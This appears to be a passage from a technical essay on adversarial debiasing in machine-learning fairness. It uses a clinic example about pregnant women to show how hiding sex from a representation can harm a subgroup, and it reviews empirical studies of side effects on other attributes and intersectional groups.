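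An adversary that also receives the true outcome, as in training for equalized odds, is a better response to this problem. Suppose half the people in each subgroup are ill and the model makes no mistakes about men. To reach the 50/52/2 rates, it denies appointments to 960 of the 1,000 ill pregnant women and gives appointments to 960 healthy women who are not pregnant. Demographic parity still holds exactly. But every ill man gets an appointment, so the adversary can infer with certainty that any ill patient who was refused is a woman.

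Equalized odds misses the harm to a subgroup only if gains elsewhere in the group offset it among people with the same true outcome, which requires some errors in the other group too. Suppose a model accepts 90% of ill men, 92% of ill women who are not pregnant and 42% of ill pregnant women, along with 10% of the healthy people in every subgroup. If 4% of the ill women are pregnant, the rate for all ill women is 0.96 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.42 = 0.90. Equalized odds holds exactly, yet 58% of the ill pregnant women go without an appointment. Kearns and colleagues note that in the example of black men and white women, error rates are also equal across race alone and sex alone if the true outcome is random and unrelated to either.

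The protection that equalized odds gives a subgroup therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If the model misses a share m of all ill women, and a share s of ill women are pregnant, it can miss at most m/s of the ill pregnant women. With s at 4%, it could miss all of them if m is 10%, but at most a quarter if m is 1%. Demographic parity sets no such limit, however accurate the model is for men, because appointments for healthy women can offset the refusal of ill ones. The limit under equalized odds covers only recorded illness, so it does not protect pregnant women whose condition their doctors overlooked.

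## What happens when the subgroup exists in only one of the groups?

A representation that reveals pregnancy also reveals sex, so training against an adversary that receives the whole representation penalizes the model for encoding pregnancy. In the 50/52/2 example, the model could still identify pregnant patients, but here it may lose that information altogether, even when a patient's care depends on it.

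### The price of keeping pregnancy in the representation

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty, and the usual logarithmic loss expresses it in units called nats. If A is sex and Z is the representation, the lowest loss any adversary can reach is H(A | Z), the uncertainty about sex that remains once the representation is known. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, use this identity to study how accuracy trades off against hiding an attribute, and *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) derives it in a few lines. With the best possible predictor and adversary, the training objective therefore becomes, apart from a constant:

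$$\min_{Z}\;\; H(Y\mid Z)\;+\;\lambda\,I(A;Z),\qquad I(A;Z)=H(A)-H(A\mid Z)$$

Here Y is the true outcome and I(A; Z) is the information that the representation carries about sex.

Suppose the representation shows only whether a patient is pregnant. Without it, the patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, so the entropy of sex is 0.693 nats. For the 2% of patients who are pregnant, the representation identifies the patient as a woman, and the entropy is zero. For the other 98%, the chance that the patient is a woman falls from 50% to 49%, and the entropy hardly changes. The average entropy is 0.679 nats, so pregnancy carries about 0.014 nats of information about sex. Keeping it in the representation adds a penalty of about 0.014λ.

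Training should keep pregnancy in the representation only if doing so lowers the task loss by more than the penalty it adds. Suppose the clinic wants to predict who needs an urgent appointment, and that half of pregnant patients and 10% of everyone else need one. If nothing else in the representation helps predict this, knowing who is pregnant lowers the task loss by about 0.010, from 0.342 to 0.332. The objective favours keeping pregnancy when λ is 0.5, because the penalty is 0.007, but favours removing it when λ is 1 and the penalty is 0.014. The break-even λ is 0.70. It would be about 3.2 if every pregnant patient needed an urgent appointment.

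The size of the subgroup barely affects this calculation. If only 0.4% of women were pregnant, the gain and the penalty would both shrink about tenfold, and the break-even point would stay close to 0.7. The result depends on how much pregnancy changes a patient's needs. In practice, an adversary may never learn to use a clue that applies to 2% of patients, and then nothing in training would push the model to remove it.

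### The least error that parity allows

A developer who raises λ far enough is trying to hide sex completely. If the representation does hide it completely, every decision based on that representation satisfies demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the limit given earlier, that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

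The proof is short. Write p for a group's base rate, q for the share of the group that the classifier marks as positive, and e for its error rate. Every person who adds to the difference between p and q is someone the classifier got wrong, so |p − q| is at most e in each group. Under demographic parity, q is the same for both groups, and therefore:

$$|p_0-p_1|\;\le\;|p_0-q|+|q-p_1|\;\le\;e_0+e_1$$

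At least one group must then have an error rate of half the difference or more. If parity holds only approximately, the lower limit falls by the remaining parity gap. The limit also does not depend on group size, so a model can have a low error rate overall while nearly all of its errors fall on a small group.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, where 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so exact parity requires the error rates for men and women to sum to at least about 20%. An ordinary network's error rates already summed to 27.5%. Adversarial training at a moderately high setting cut the parity gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the sum to 29.5%. A setting ten times as strong cut the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36.0%. Overly strong adversarial training can therefore push the total error far above the theorem's minimum.

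Zhao and Gordon do not discuss pregnancy, but their proof also applies when pregnancy is the thing to be predicted. The base rate is then 4% for women and 0% for men, so any classifier that satisfies parity between the sexes must have error rates that sum to at least 4%. Three classifiers that reach this minimum treat pregnant women very differently:

| Classifier | Women flagged as pregnant | Men flagged as pregnant | Error rate, women | Error rate, men |
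|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises no pregnancies | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Recognises half | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Recognises all | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Pregnant women could therefore bear the whole cost by going unrecognised, or men could bear it through false alarms.

### Even odds at best

The last classifier in the table finds every pregnant woman, but half the people it flags are men. No classifier can do better on this score if the representation hides sex completely. Whatever value z the representation takes, the chance that the patient is a woman must then be 50%, the same as in the whole population. Every pregnant patient is a woman, so:

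$$P(\text{pregnant}\mid z)\;\le\;P(\text{woman}\mid z)\;=\;P(\text{woman})\;=\;0.5$$

The cap on confidence that someone belongs to the subgroup equals the share of the population in the group that contains it. If women are 30% of a clinic's patients, a representation that hides sex can't support more than 30% confidence that any given patient is pregnant.

To reach even 50%, the encoder in the city of 100,000 would have to give 2,000 men the same representations as the 2,000 pregnant women, even though other men with similar records kept their usual ones. Parikh and colleagues note that hiding an attribute can require a model to treat similar patients from different groups differently so that the groups look the same. If the encoder instead spreads pregnant women evenly among everyone else, the chance of pregnancy is 2% for every patient and the representation contains no information about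 it.

### When the lost information does harm

Suppose a model picks a blood-pressure drug for 1,000 patients, 20 of them pregnant. ACE inhibitors are a common choice but can harm a fetus, so the 20 need a different drug. If the representation contains nothing about pregnancy, the model's best choice is the same for everyone, and all 20 get an ACE inhibitor. If the representation groups the 20 women with 20 men, the model can give all 40 the alternative, and the only downside is that 20 men don't get their first-choice drug.

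Almost any doctor would prefer the second result, but both results include 20 wrong prescriptions. The logarithmic loss favours the grouping because it leaves less uncertainty about who needs which drug. But to reach this solution, the model would have to learn to misplace a particular set of men, and it isn't obvious that training would lead it there. The cap also matters more for some decisions than for others. A 50% chance of pregnancy is reason enough to avoid a risky drug, but it is a poor basis for booking a midwife appointment.

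Now suppose the model examines X-rays of injured wrists to find fractures. Once it has the image, information about whether the patient is pregnant doesn't improve the diagnosis. Removing pregnancy from the representation therefore leaves the task loss unchanged, and the model remains as accurate for pregnant women as before.

Urgent appointments fall between these cases. Pregnancy affects who needs one, but many men need one too, so the representation can record that a case is urgent without recording why. In the example above, 11.6% of women and 10% of men need an urgent appointment. If the records clearly show who needs one, parity requires error rates that sum to only 1.6%, and the model can serve nearly every pregnant woman correctly. The danger is greatest when the subgroup needs something that nobody in the other group needs. It is also serious when an organisation shares the representation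 for uses it can't foresee, as in the design of Madras and colleagues, because a later user may also need to know why a case is urgent.

It is less clear how often removal is harmless in practice. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that when new data resemble the training data, removing sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept cannot be harmless. Yet Parikh and colleagues found that removal did very little harm on chest X-rays. The AUC for recovering sex fell from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64, while the AUC for diagnosing two heart and lung conditions fell by only 0.01. Ordinary networks evidently encode more about sex than these tasks need. But an average over all patients would barely change if the loss were confined to 2% of them, so this result is only weak evidence that removal is safe for pregnant women.

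### If the adversary only partly succeeds

The cap of 50% assumes that the representation hides sex perfectly, which real representations don't do. Protecting pregnant women requires only a little leakage. A perfect pregnancy flag would rank 4% of women above every man and leave everyone else tied, which gives an AUC for sex of 0.04 + 0.96/2 = 0.52. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the most successful attempts to hide the attribute overall still left an AUC between 0.52 and 0.58. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses adversarial training on a model for many kinds of tables, reports 0.542 at a high setting. Both results leave enough leakage, in principle, to mark every pregnant woman.

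However, the leak may come from anything that correlates with sex, not necessarily from pregnancy. Removal methods are also leaving less information behind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a newer method on short biographies. Classifiers trained after the removal could identify the person's gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than by always guessing the more common one. In the running example, a perfect pregnancy flag would give an adversary an advantage of 2 points, so the best methods are approaching the point where they would remove even that much information.

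Adversarial training probably can't remove a protected attribute completely yet. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes its removal as often incomplete. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated searches to find the classifier that best recovered the attribute. At many settings, these classifiers recovered it from adversarially trained representations well above chance. On the Compas dataset, the model's decisions looked fair while its representation still revealed the attribute.

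To explain their result, Cerrato and colleagues argue that a network keeps different people distinct if it has no randomness and its activation functions never give two inputs the same output. With exact arithmetic, such a network removes no information and can only make it harder to extract. Their theorem doesn't cover the common ReLU activation, which turns all negative inputs into zero, but their version with ReLU didn't remove information consistently either.

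This leak may only partly help pregnant women. A determined researcher might recover pregnancy from the clinic's representation, but the clinic's own predictor may be too simple to do so, in which case the surviving information won't help anyone get the right drug. A developer who relies on the leak is also relying on the debiasing method failing to fully remove the protected attribute.

### Hiding sex only among people with the same outcome

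A more principled solution is to let the representation keep differences that come from the outcome itself. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train two adversaries, one on people with the outcome and one on people without it. If neither can recover sex from the representation, any classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds. The acceptance rates of men and women can then differ by as much as their base rates do, so the lower limit on their combined error can fall to zero.

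The method also weights the two outcomes equally, however rare one of them is. On Adult, other methods left a difference of about 12 points between men's and women's error rates, and this method almost eliminated the difference at its strongest setting. But total error rose, because high incomes are uncommon in Adult and equal weighting lowers accuracy on the more common outcome. On Compas, where the two outcomes are about equally common, the method lost less accuracy than the other methods.

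Parikh and colleagues compare the two targets more clearly, using five tabular datasets. Hiding the attribute overall lowered task AUC by 0.07 to 0.19, while hiding it only within outcomes lowered it by at most 0.03.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied a medical case with a nearly one-sided subgroup. They took 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital and tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube while preserving the ability to detect a collapsed lung. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. They used a linear method that needs no adversary and adjusts a finished representation until its average is the same with and without a tube. Removing information about the tube across all patients made collapsed lungs harder to detect, and still left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.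 Removing it only within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy.

For pregnant women, the benefit depends on the outcome. If the outcome is pregnancy itself, the problem disappears, because everyone with that outcome is a woman and there is no difference between the sexes to hide. If the outcome is needing an urgent appointment, the representation can record the need but still has to hide the reason. In the city, 1,000 pregnant women, 4,800 other women and 5,000 men need an urgent appointment. Women are 54% of these patients, so within this group the cap on recognising pregnancy rises only from 50% to 54%.

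Parikh and colleagues describe the same problem with disease severity. If a disease is more severe in one sex, hiding sex among the ill forces the encoder to represent patients with different severity in the same way. A doctor who used that representation to choose a treatment would be misled about some patients. The same applies to unlabelled subtypes of a disease. Matching within outcomes therefore protects little beyond the recorded decision.

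### Giving the predictor the relevant facts

A developer who knows that pregnancy matters can exempt it from the fairness requirement. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) lets developers declare certain facts "fair variables", meaning that differences due to them don't count as unfair. The decision must then be independent of sex only among people with the same values of these variables. This requirement is demographic parity when there are no fair variables, and equalized odds when the true outcome is the fair variable.

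Xu and colleagues illustrate their fairness condition with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall but the pattern changed once researchers looked at each department separately. They train for this condition with a single penalty, which also works for continuous variables such as age. Training a separate adversary for each value of the fair variable, here the department, fails when there are many values because each adversary has data on too few people.

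If pregnancy is a fair variable, the representation can reveal it without penalty. But the method does not constrain how the model treats pregnant women, and neither does an adversary for sex that also receives pregnancy status. Whether the model uses the information well depends on the task loss.

A simpler fix is to leave the representation alone and pass the pregnancy column directly to the clinic's predictor. If the representation hides sex, using the column changes decisions for at most 4% of women, so it can open a parity gap of at most 4 percentage points between the sexes. For the blood-pressure drug, a gap of that size seems easy to accept.

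Both fixes require someone to decide which facts are legitimate. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out that this choice has to come from law or knowledge of the field because the mathematics cannot justify it, and that the chosen variables may themselves reflect past unfairness. The same pregnancy column could be used to change a prescription, which is legitimate, or to refuse a job interview, which is not. Both fixes also need that column, which the clinic in the running example lacks.

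### Hiding sex overall and within outcomes at once

A cautious developer might try to satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds by hiding sex across the whole population and again within each outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that this leaves nothing to predict with. If base rates differ, a representation that meets both conditions carries no information about the outcome. (The title refers to another of their results, that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair.)

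The reason takes only a few lines. Let D₁ be the distribution of representations among people with the outcome and D₀ the distribution among people without it. Hiding sex within outcomes makes both the same for men and women. Each sex's overall distribution is then a mixture of D₁ and D₀ in proportions set by its base rate. Hiding sex overall makes the two mixtures equal:

$$p_0D_1+(1-p_0)D_0=p_1D_1+(1-p_1)D_0\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;(p_0-p_1)(D_1-D_0)=0$$

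Since the base rates differ, D₁ and D₀ must be identical. People with and without the outcome look the same.

The theorem assumes that both base rates lie strictly between 0% and 100%, so it doesn't cover pregnancy as the outcome, where the rate for men is zero. The same conclusion follows from a separate argument. Hiding sex among people who aren't pregnant gives men the same distribution as non-pregnant women, and hiding sex overall gives men the same distribution as all women. Pregnant women must then have the same distribution as other women, so the representation contains no information about who is pregnant. He et al. prove a similar conflict for linear removal.

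Matsui Smola and Smola also show how well a model can still perform if a developer accepts some unfairness, which makes the exact result less severe than it can sound. For yes-or-no decisions, the total unfairness is the gap in acceptance rates between the sexes plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Within either sex, the difference between the model's true and false positive rates can be at most this total divided by the difference in base rates. For urgent appointments, where base rates differ by 1.6 points, perfect decisions need a total of only 1.6 points. In the town where 40% of women and 20% of men had the condition, perfect decisions would need a total of 20 points.

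They then trained adversarial and other fair encoders on Adult, Compas and census data from California. Every result stayed within the limit, and most fell well short of it, so the encoders lost more predictive information than the theorem requires for the unfairness that remained. Hiding a protected attribute therefore makes some loss of information unavoidable, but current methods could avoid much of what they lose.

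## How often do experiments find that debiasing harms other groups or subgroups?

Experiments regularly find that debiasing for one attribute makes a model less fair in some other way. How often this happens depends on the debiasing method and on what the researchers measured. Some experiments debias for sex and then check the gap between racial groups. Others compare combinations, such as black women and white men, or compare protected groups within each age band. Only a few experiments train an adversary, so much of the evidence about adversarial debiasing is indirect.

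### Harm to another protected attribute

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 debiasing methods, including adversarial debiasing, on five datasets. These were Adult, Compas, a dataset of credit card customers, and two datasets from different years of an American medical survey, where the model predicts a person's use of healthcare. Each dataset has two protected attributes, either sex and race or sex and age. They debiased for one attribute and checked whether the gap on the other grew. With four types of model and three fairness measures, this gave 120 scenarios per method, each averaged over 20 runs.

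The gap on the other attribute grew in 57.5% of scenarios across all the methods, and in 64.2% for adversarial debiasing. Rates for individual methods ranged from 22.5% to 88.3%.

These figures look more alarming than they are because they count any increase in a gap, however small. A method with no real effect on the other attribute would still appear to widen its gap about half the time by chance. Reweighting, which counts some training records more heavily than others to balance outcomes between groups, widened the gap in 49.2% of scenarios. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted the scenarios in which the harm was both statistically significant and large. Reweighting met both conditions in only 2.5% of scenarios, but adversarial debiasing met them in 40.0%, so chance probably doesn't explain the side effects of adversarial debiasing.

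An effect is "large" here if, when debiased and ordinary runs are compared in pairs, the debiased run has the wider gap in at least about 71% of the pairs. A gap that grows by half a percentage point can qualify if it does so consistently enough. The 40% figure therefore shows that the harm recurs from run to run, but it doesn't measure how much anyone lost. The 120 scenarios also aren't independent tests, because the three fairness measures come from the same predictions and two of the datasets are consecutive years of one survey.

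Chen and colleagues explain how such harm can arise with a simpler method, reject option classification, which widened the gap for the other protected attribute in 85.0% of scenarios. It changes only uncertain decisions, giving favourable ones to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. If a developer uses it to reduce the gap between men and women, the uncertain cases tend to be non-white men and white women, since each has one advantage and one disadvantage. The method then gives unfavourable decisions to non-white men and favourable ones to white women, which widens the racial gap. Adversarial training doesn't follow this rule, but it could plausibly have a similar effect, because small changes to a model also affect borderline decisions first.

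*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a related risk, the "debiasing paradox". Suppose that being a woman and looking after children both lower a person's pay, and that women are more likely to look after children. Correcting for gender alone may disadvantage men who look after children, or women who don't. This example is hypothetical, but it resembles the pregnancy example because in both, the correction ignores a trait that is more common in one sex.

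The relationship between the attributes may affect how often harm occurs. Chen and colleagues expected less harm when people who are privileged on one attribute tend to be privileged on the other, and they found this pattern across their ten dataset-attribute pairs (correlation −0.64). However, the attributes were only weakly related in every dataset, and the two years of the medical survey don't fit the pattern well. The relationship between sex and race was almost identical in both years, yet the methods widened the gap on the other attribute in 64% to 74% of scenarios in one year and 49% to 52% in the other.

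In the running example, being pregnant and being a woman have a correlation of about 0.14, which is higher than for any pair of attributes in the study. This correlation is positive only because no men are pregnant, so it doesn't guarantee that debiasing in favour of women helps pregnant women, though it usually would if the pattern held.

More recent work suggests that the choice of method matters most. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the same five datasets with seven methods, none of them adversarial. Two methods that add artificial records to the training data increased the gaps on the other attribute by between 37% and 111% on average. The other five, two of which the researchers designed themselves, changed those gaps by less than 4%. One of the five, FairMask, had widened the other gap in exactly half of the earlier study's scenarios,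 which supports treating a score near 50% as noise.

Xiao and colleagues argue that adding records changes the correlations among all the features, whereas changing only the protected attribute leaves most of them unchanged. Adversarial training can change how the model uses every feature, so it may carry more of this risk. The 40% figure fits that explanation, but neither study tested it directly. A large percentage increase in a gap may also amount to only a few points. In the medical data, the ordinary models' acceptance rates differed by only 3 to 5 points between racial groups, so doubling that gap would add 3 to 5 points.

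*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) summarizes two more medical studies with similar findings, both published in 2025. Wang and Yang found that debiasing healthcare models for one attribute can widen the gaps on others. Dang and colleagues, who also studied healthcare models, found that this widening depends on the method and, above all, on how the attributes correlate.

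### Side effects in language models

In their own experiment, Paraschou and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to prefer unbiased answers to questions about gender, then tested them on gender and other attributes, including age, disability and religion. The questions come from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one example, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model is asked who is a good preschool teacher. If the text gives no evidence about either teacher, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions of the question include enough evidence to answer it.

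Overall accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models, but this hid declines on questions without enough evidence. On those questions, accuracy about physical appearance fell in all three models, and accuracy about sexual orientation and disability fell in Llama 3.1. All of these declines were statistically significant.

The cause is less clear. Accuracy rose most on questions that the text answers, by 26% in one model, so the training may have made the models more likely to choose an answer. That would raise accuracy when the text contains an answer and lower it when it doesn't, even without any special link between gender and appearance. But average accuracy on the unanswerable questions also rose slightly, so this can be only part of the explanation. Some of the gain in the weakest model, Mistral 7B, came from giving more answers in the required format.

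*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) found more widespread harm. The researchers applied four debiasing techniques to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn. Two techniques remove a direction associated with the attribute from the model's internal activations, one edits the model's weights, and one adds an instruction to the prompt. The score on the targeted attribute improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores on the other attributes got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases.

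But a worse score doesn't necessarily mean more bias, because the score multiplies coherence by how evenly the model chooses between stereotypes and their opposites. Suppose a model scores 90 for coherence and prefers the stereotype 60% of the time. Its combined score is 90 × 40/50 = 72. If debiasing lowers coherence to 80 without changing the preference, the combined score falls to 64. Some of the 31.5% probably reflects this kind of loss in coherence. The techniques also lowered scores on the biases they targeted. Debiasing for profession, for example, lowered the average profession score by 3.2 points.

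Small test sets make the results even less certain. The test has 976 examples about race but only 78 about religion, where Chand and colleagues found both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. A changed preference on a single religion example could move the combined score by about 2.3 points, close to the average effects they report. They acknowledge that having so few examples may exaggerate the changes.

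Neither study used an adversary, and their models are much smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026. Both show that, in a very different kind of system, correcting one attribute can disturb others. But they measure the language a model uses about groups, not the decisions that a clinic's patients depend on.

### Harm to combinations of attributes

Chen and colleagues also debiased for both attributes at once and measured the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of the four combinations, such as white men and non-white women. This is a more demanding test of adversarial debiasing because the developer has named every attribute that matters. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap in only 36.7% of 60 scenarios, while reweighting narrowed it in 90.0%.

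| Method | Debiasing for one attribute widened the gap on the other | Widened it with a large effect | Debiasing for both narrowed the gap between combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Fair-SMOTE (adds artificial records) | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| MAAT (combines several models) | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |

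The same four researchers developed MAAT, the method with the best result for combinations. Reweighting is much older and simpler, so its success is harder to attribute to a favourable choice of tests.

The result for adversarial debiasing depends heavily on the measure of fairness. On average, the gap in acceptance rates between combinations fell by 0.4 percentage points (3.7% in relative terms), but the gap in true positive rates grew by 4.6 points (57.5%), and the measure that averages true and false positive rates worsened by 3.2 points (48.6%). A developer who checked only demographic parity would therefore report a small improvement. Average accuracy did not change, so checking it would not have revealed the problem either. Some divergence between the measures is expected, because demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ.

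The relative figures make the harm look larger than the absolute ones do, because a small increase is a large percentage of a tiny gap. The two averages can also have opposite signs. Under Fair-SMOTE, the gap in acceptance rates shrank by an average of 0.4 points, but the average percentage change was an increase of 15.2%.

Poor tuning may explain part of the adversary's weak performance, since adversarial training is unstable. Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, trained an adversary for combinations of attributes and tried a wide range of strengths. Their adversary narrowed the gaps on Adult and on a set of law students' records, at slightly lower accuracy than the two methods they compared it with. They suspect that adversaries work best when an attribute has two values and need more tuning when there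 are several attributes with more than two values.

In their data, an untreated model correctly identified 96% of the white men who would pass the bar exam but only 77% of the black women. Deleting the columns for sex and race raised the figure for black women to 83%, left white men at 96%, and lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 86%. The deletion helped the worst-served group here, although deleting a column often fails to remove bias. Adversarial debiasing should have to outperform this simple baseline as well as an untreated model.

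There is also evidence that people with the worst-off combinations of protected attributes usually gain. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), seven methods that targeted several attributes at once generally raised acceptance rates for the two least privileged combinations but tended to lower the rate for the most privileged one.

### Removing several attributes from a representation

The experiments above compare decisions. Researchers who work with text have also tested what happens to combinations when they remove attributes from a representation.

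In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) used iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute from a finished representation, deletes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process with a new classifier. It aims to hide the attribute, as adversarial training does, but it does not train the representation to fool a classifier.

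The method was tested on hate speech detection, using tweets labelled with the author's gender, age, location and race. These four attributes define 80 overlapping subgroups, from all women to combinations of all four. A subgroup's violation is the difference between its true positive rate and the overall rate. Compared with no debiasing, removing information attribute by attribute reduced the average violation from 0.102 to 0.079 but barely changed the largest, which went from 0.338 to 0.333.

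This was the result when the researchers allowed the model to lose about 5% of its performance. When they allowed a 10% loss, the largest violation fell to 0.242. With a version of the method that targeted all 80 subgroups, the largest violation was 0.453 at the 5% limit, worse than with no debiasing, and 0.199 at the 10% limit.

Such a large swing is probably partly noise. The test set had about 5,000 tweets, or roughly 310 for each combination of all four attributes, and only the hateful ones affect the true positive rate. If a subgroup had 20 hateful tweets and the model's true detection rate was 80%, the measured rate would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. Among 80 such estimates, the largest violation will tend to be large even if the model is fair. A violation can also mean that the model does unusually well for a subgroup, so the subgroup with the largest violation isn't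 necessarily harmed.

Removing gender and economic status separately worked better in the second task, telling nurses from surgeons by their biographies, where it lowered the largest violation from 0.350 to 0.291. In both tasks, a model trained with explicit limits on the violations did better than projection. Removing attributes one at a time therefore seems more likely to help the worst-served subgroup a little than to make things worse for it.

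Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) tested an adversary in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, using tweets whose writers' age and gender were known, each with two categories. After debiasing, they trained new classifiers to recover age and gender. They scored these classifiers by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and subtracted the score for always guessing the most common answer.

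| Excess F1 score when predicting | Age | Gender | Age and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without debiasing | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial method | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| FaRM, attributes separately | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| FaRM, attributes together | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The adversarial method hid age and gender fairly well but still revealed the combination of the two. A representation could, for instance, mark older men and younger women the same way, which would reveal nothing about age or gender alone. The method also hardly increased the effort a new classifier needs to learn the combination, a second measure of protection, which rose from 117.2 to 118.5.

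FaRM, the researchers' own method, makes the representations of people in the same group as different from each other as possible, which leaves no common pattern for a classifier to learn. It almost eliminated the leak even when it handled the attributes separately, so hiding each attribute thoroughly may be enough in practice. F1 on the main task fell by about 2 points. Basu Roy Chowdhury also led the work on the adversarial method, so that method is unlikely to be a deliberately weak baseline.

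These results show that an adversary can miss a combination of attributes, but they don't show whether anyone got a worse decision. A later model could use leaked information about age and gender together to discriminate against older women, but it could also use it to meet needs that only older women have.

### Gaps inside age bands

The age-band experiment by Grari and colleagues, which found generally smaller but uneven gaps after debiasing, comes closest to testing subgroups that training ignores. They then ran a stricter test on three datasets. On Compas, they divided defendants by age band and gender into 12 subgroups, which were not given to the training procedure, and recorded only the widest racial gap in any subgroup. Among models with an overall gap of at most 5 points, the methods designed for overall averages, including the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues, still slightly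 reduced the widest subgroup gap. ROAD, a training method that Grari and colleagues designed to reduce gaps within subgroups, reduced it more.

The result also depends on how the researchers define the subgroups. On the law students' data, they tried 12 definitions, with age bands from 5 to 20 years wide and with or without a split by gender. The widest gap changed from one definition to the next, although the model stayed the same. Their method usually had a smaller widest gap than the global method, but not for every definition.

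Grari and colleagues left out subgroups of fewer than 50 people because the gaps in such small groups are too volatile. For example, suppose a clinic's model accepts half of all men and half of all women regardless of age, and a researcher tests it on 12 subgroups, each with 25 men and 25 women. The measured gap in each subgroup has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the widest of the 12 gaps will typically be about 27 points, even though the model is fair. With 100 men and 100 women in each subgroup, the widest gap would still be about 14 points.

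Excluding small groups makes the measurement more reliable but leaves out people who are likely to be neglected. All 20 pregnant women in the town would be left out because their group is smaller than the threshold.

Repeating the experiment and checking it by another method can help. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) did both in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, which studies a different harm, the risk that an attacker can tell whether a person's record was in the training data. Fairness methods raised this risk in some cases but not others, depending on the model, the size of the subgroup and the method. They averaged 20 runs and confirmed the pattern with attacks that rely on fewer statistical assumptions. None of the five fairness methods they tested was adversarial.

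### The untested case of pregnancy

None of these studies tested a subgroup that exists in only one of the groups and that the training procedure has no information about. The age bands and racial groups all contain both men and women. The age bands were hidden in that nobody specified them to the training procedure, but age was among the features.

Grari and colleagues' local measure could not detect the harm to pregnant women directly, because it compares the protected groups within a subgroup, and this subgroup contains no men. Comparing men and women in an age band that contains many pregnant women would help only a little, because gains for the other women in the band could still hide the harm.

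A direct test would need records that include pregnancy. Researchers would withhold that column from training, train the same model many times with and without an adversary for sex, and compare how many of the pregnant women who needed an appointment got one. They would also need to vary λ, since a weak adversary may have no effect and a strong one may make the model worse for everybody.

A dataset the size of Compas, with 7,214 people, would give only a crude answer. If 2% of them were pregnant and the researchers held back 30% of the records for testing, each test set would include about 43 pregnant women. The margin of error on an acceptance rate near 50% would be about 15 points either way. Repeating the split 20 times would reduce the effect of an unlucky division, but it would reuse the same 144 women. The researchers could detect a fall from 50% to 2%, but not a fall of 5 points. Estimating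 the rate to within 5 points would take about 384 pregnant women in the test set, which means about 19,000 patients in the test set and 64,000 in all. That is still a realistic number for a large hospital.

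## Who gains and who loses when the gap between groups closes?

A fairness gap is the difference between two rates, so a smaller gap doesn't show whether the worse-off group gained or the better-off group lost. Suppose the clinic in the town of 1,000 offers appointments to 250 of the 500 men and 200 of the 500 women. A model could reach demographic parity in several ways:

| Change | Men with an appointment | Women with an appointment | Total |
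|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 450 |
| Raise the women's rate | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 500 |
| Lower the men's rate | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 400 |
| Move 25 appointments from men to women | 225 (45%) | 225 (45%) | 450 |

Lowering only the men's rate means that fifty men lose an appointment and no woman gains one. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group.

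If the gap is in true positive rates, a model can also close it by changing which members of a group it selects. Suppose 90 of 100 ill men (90%) and 160 of 200 ill women (80%) get an appointment, as do 40 healthy women. Moving 20 appointments from healthy women to ill women raises the rate for ill women to 90%, which closes the gap without changing the total number of appointments women get.

That exchange is an improvement, but group totals can also hide a harmful exchange. For example, a model may accept more women overall but fewer pregnant women.

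### Why the better-off group often loses

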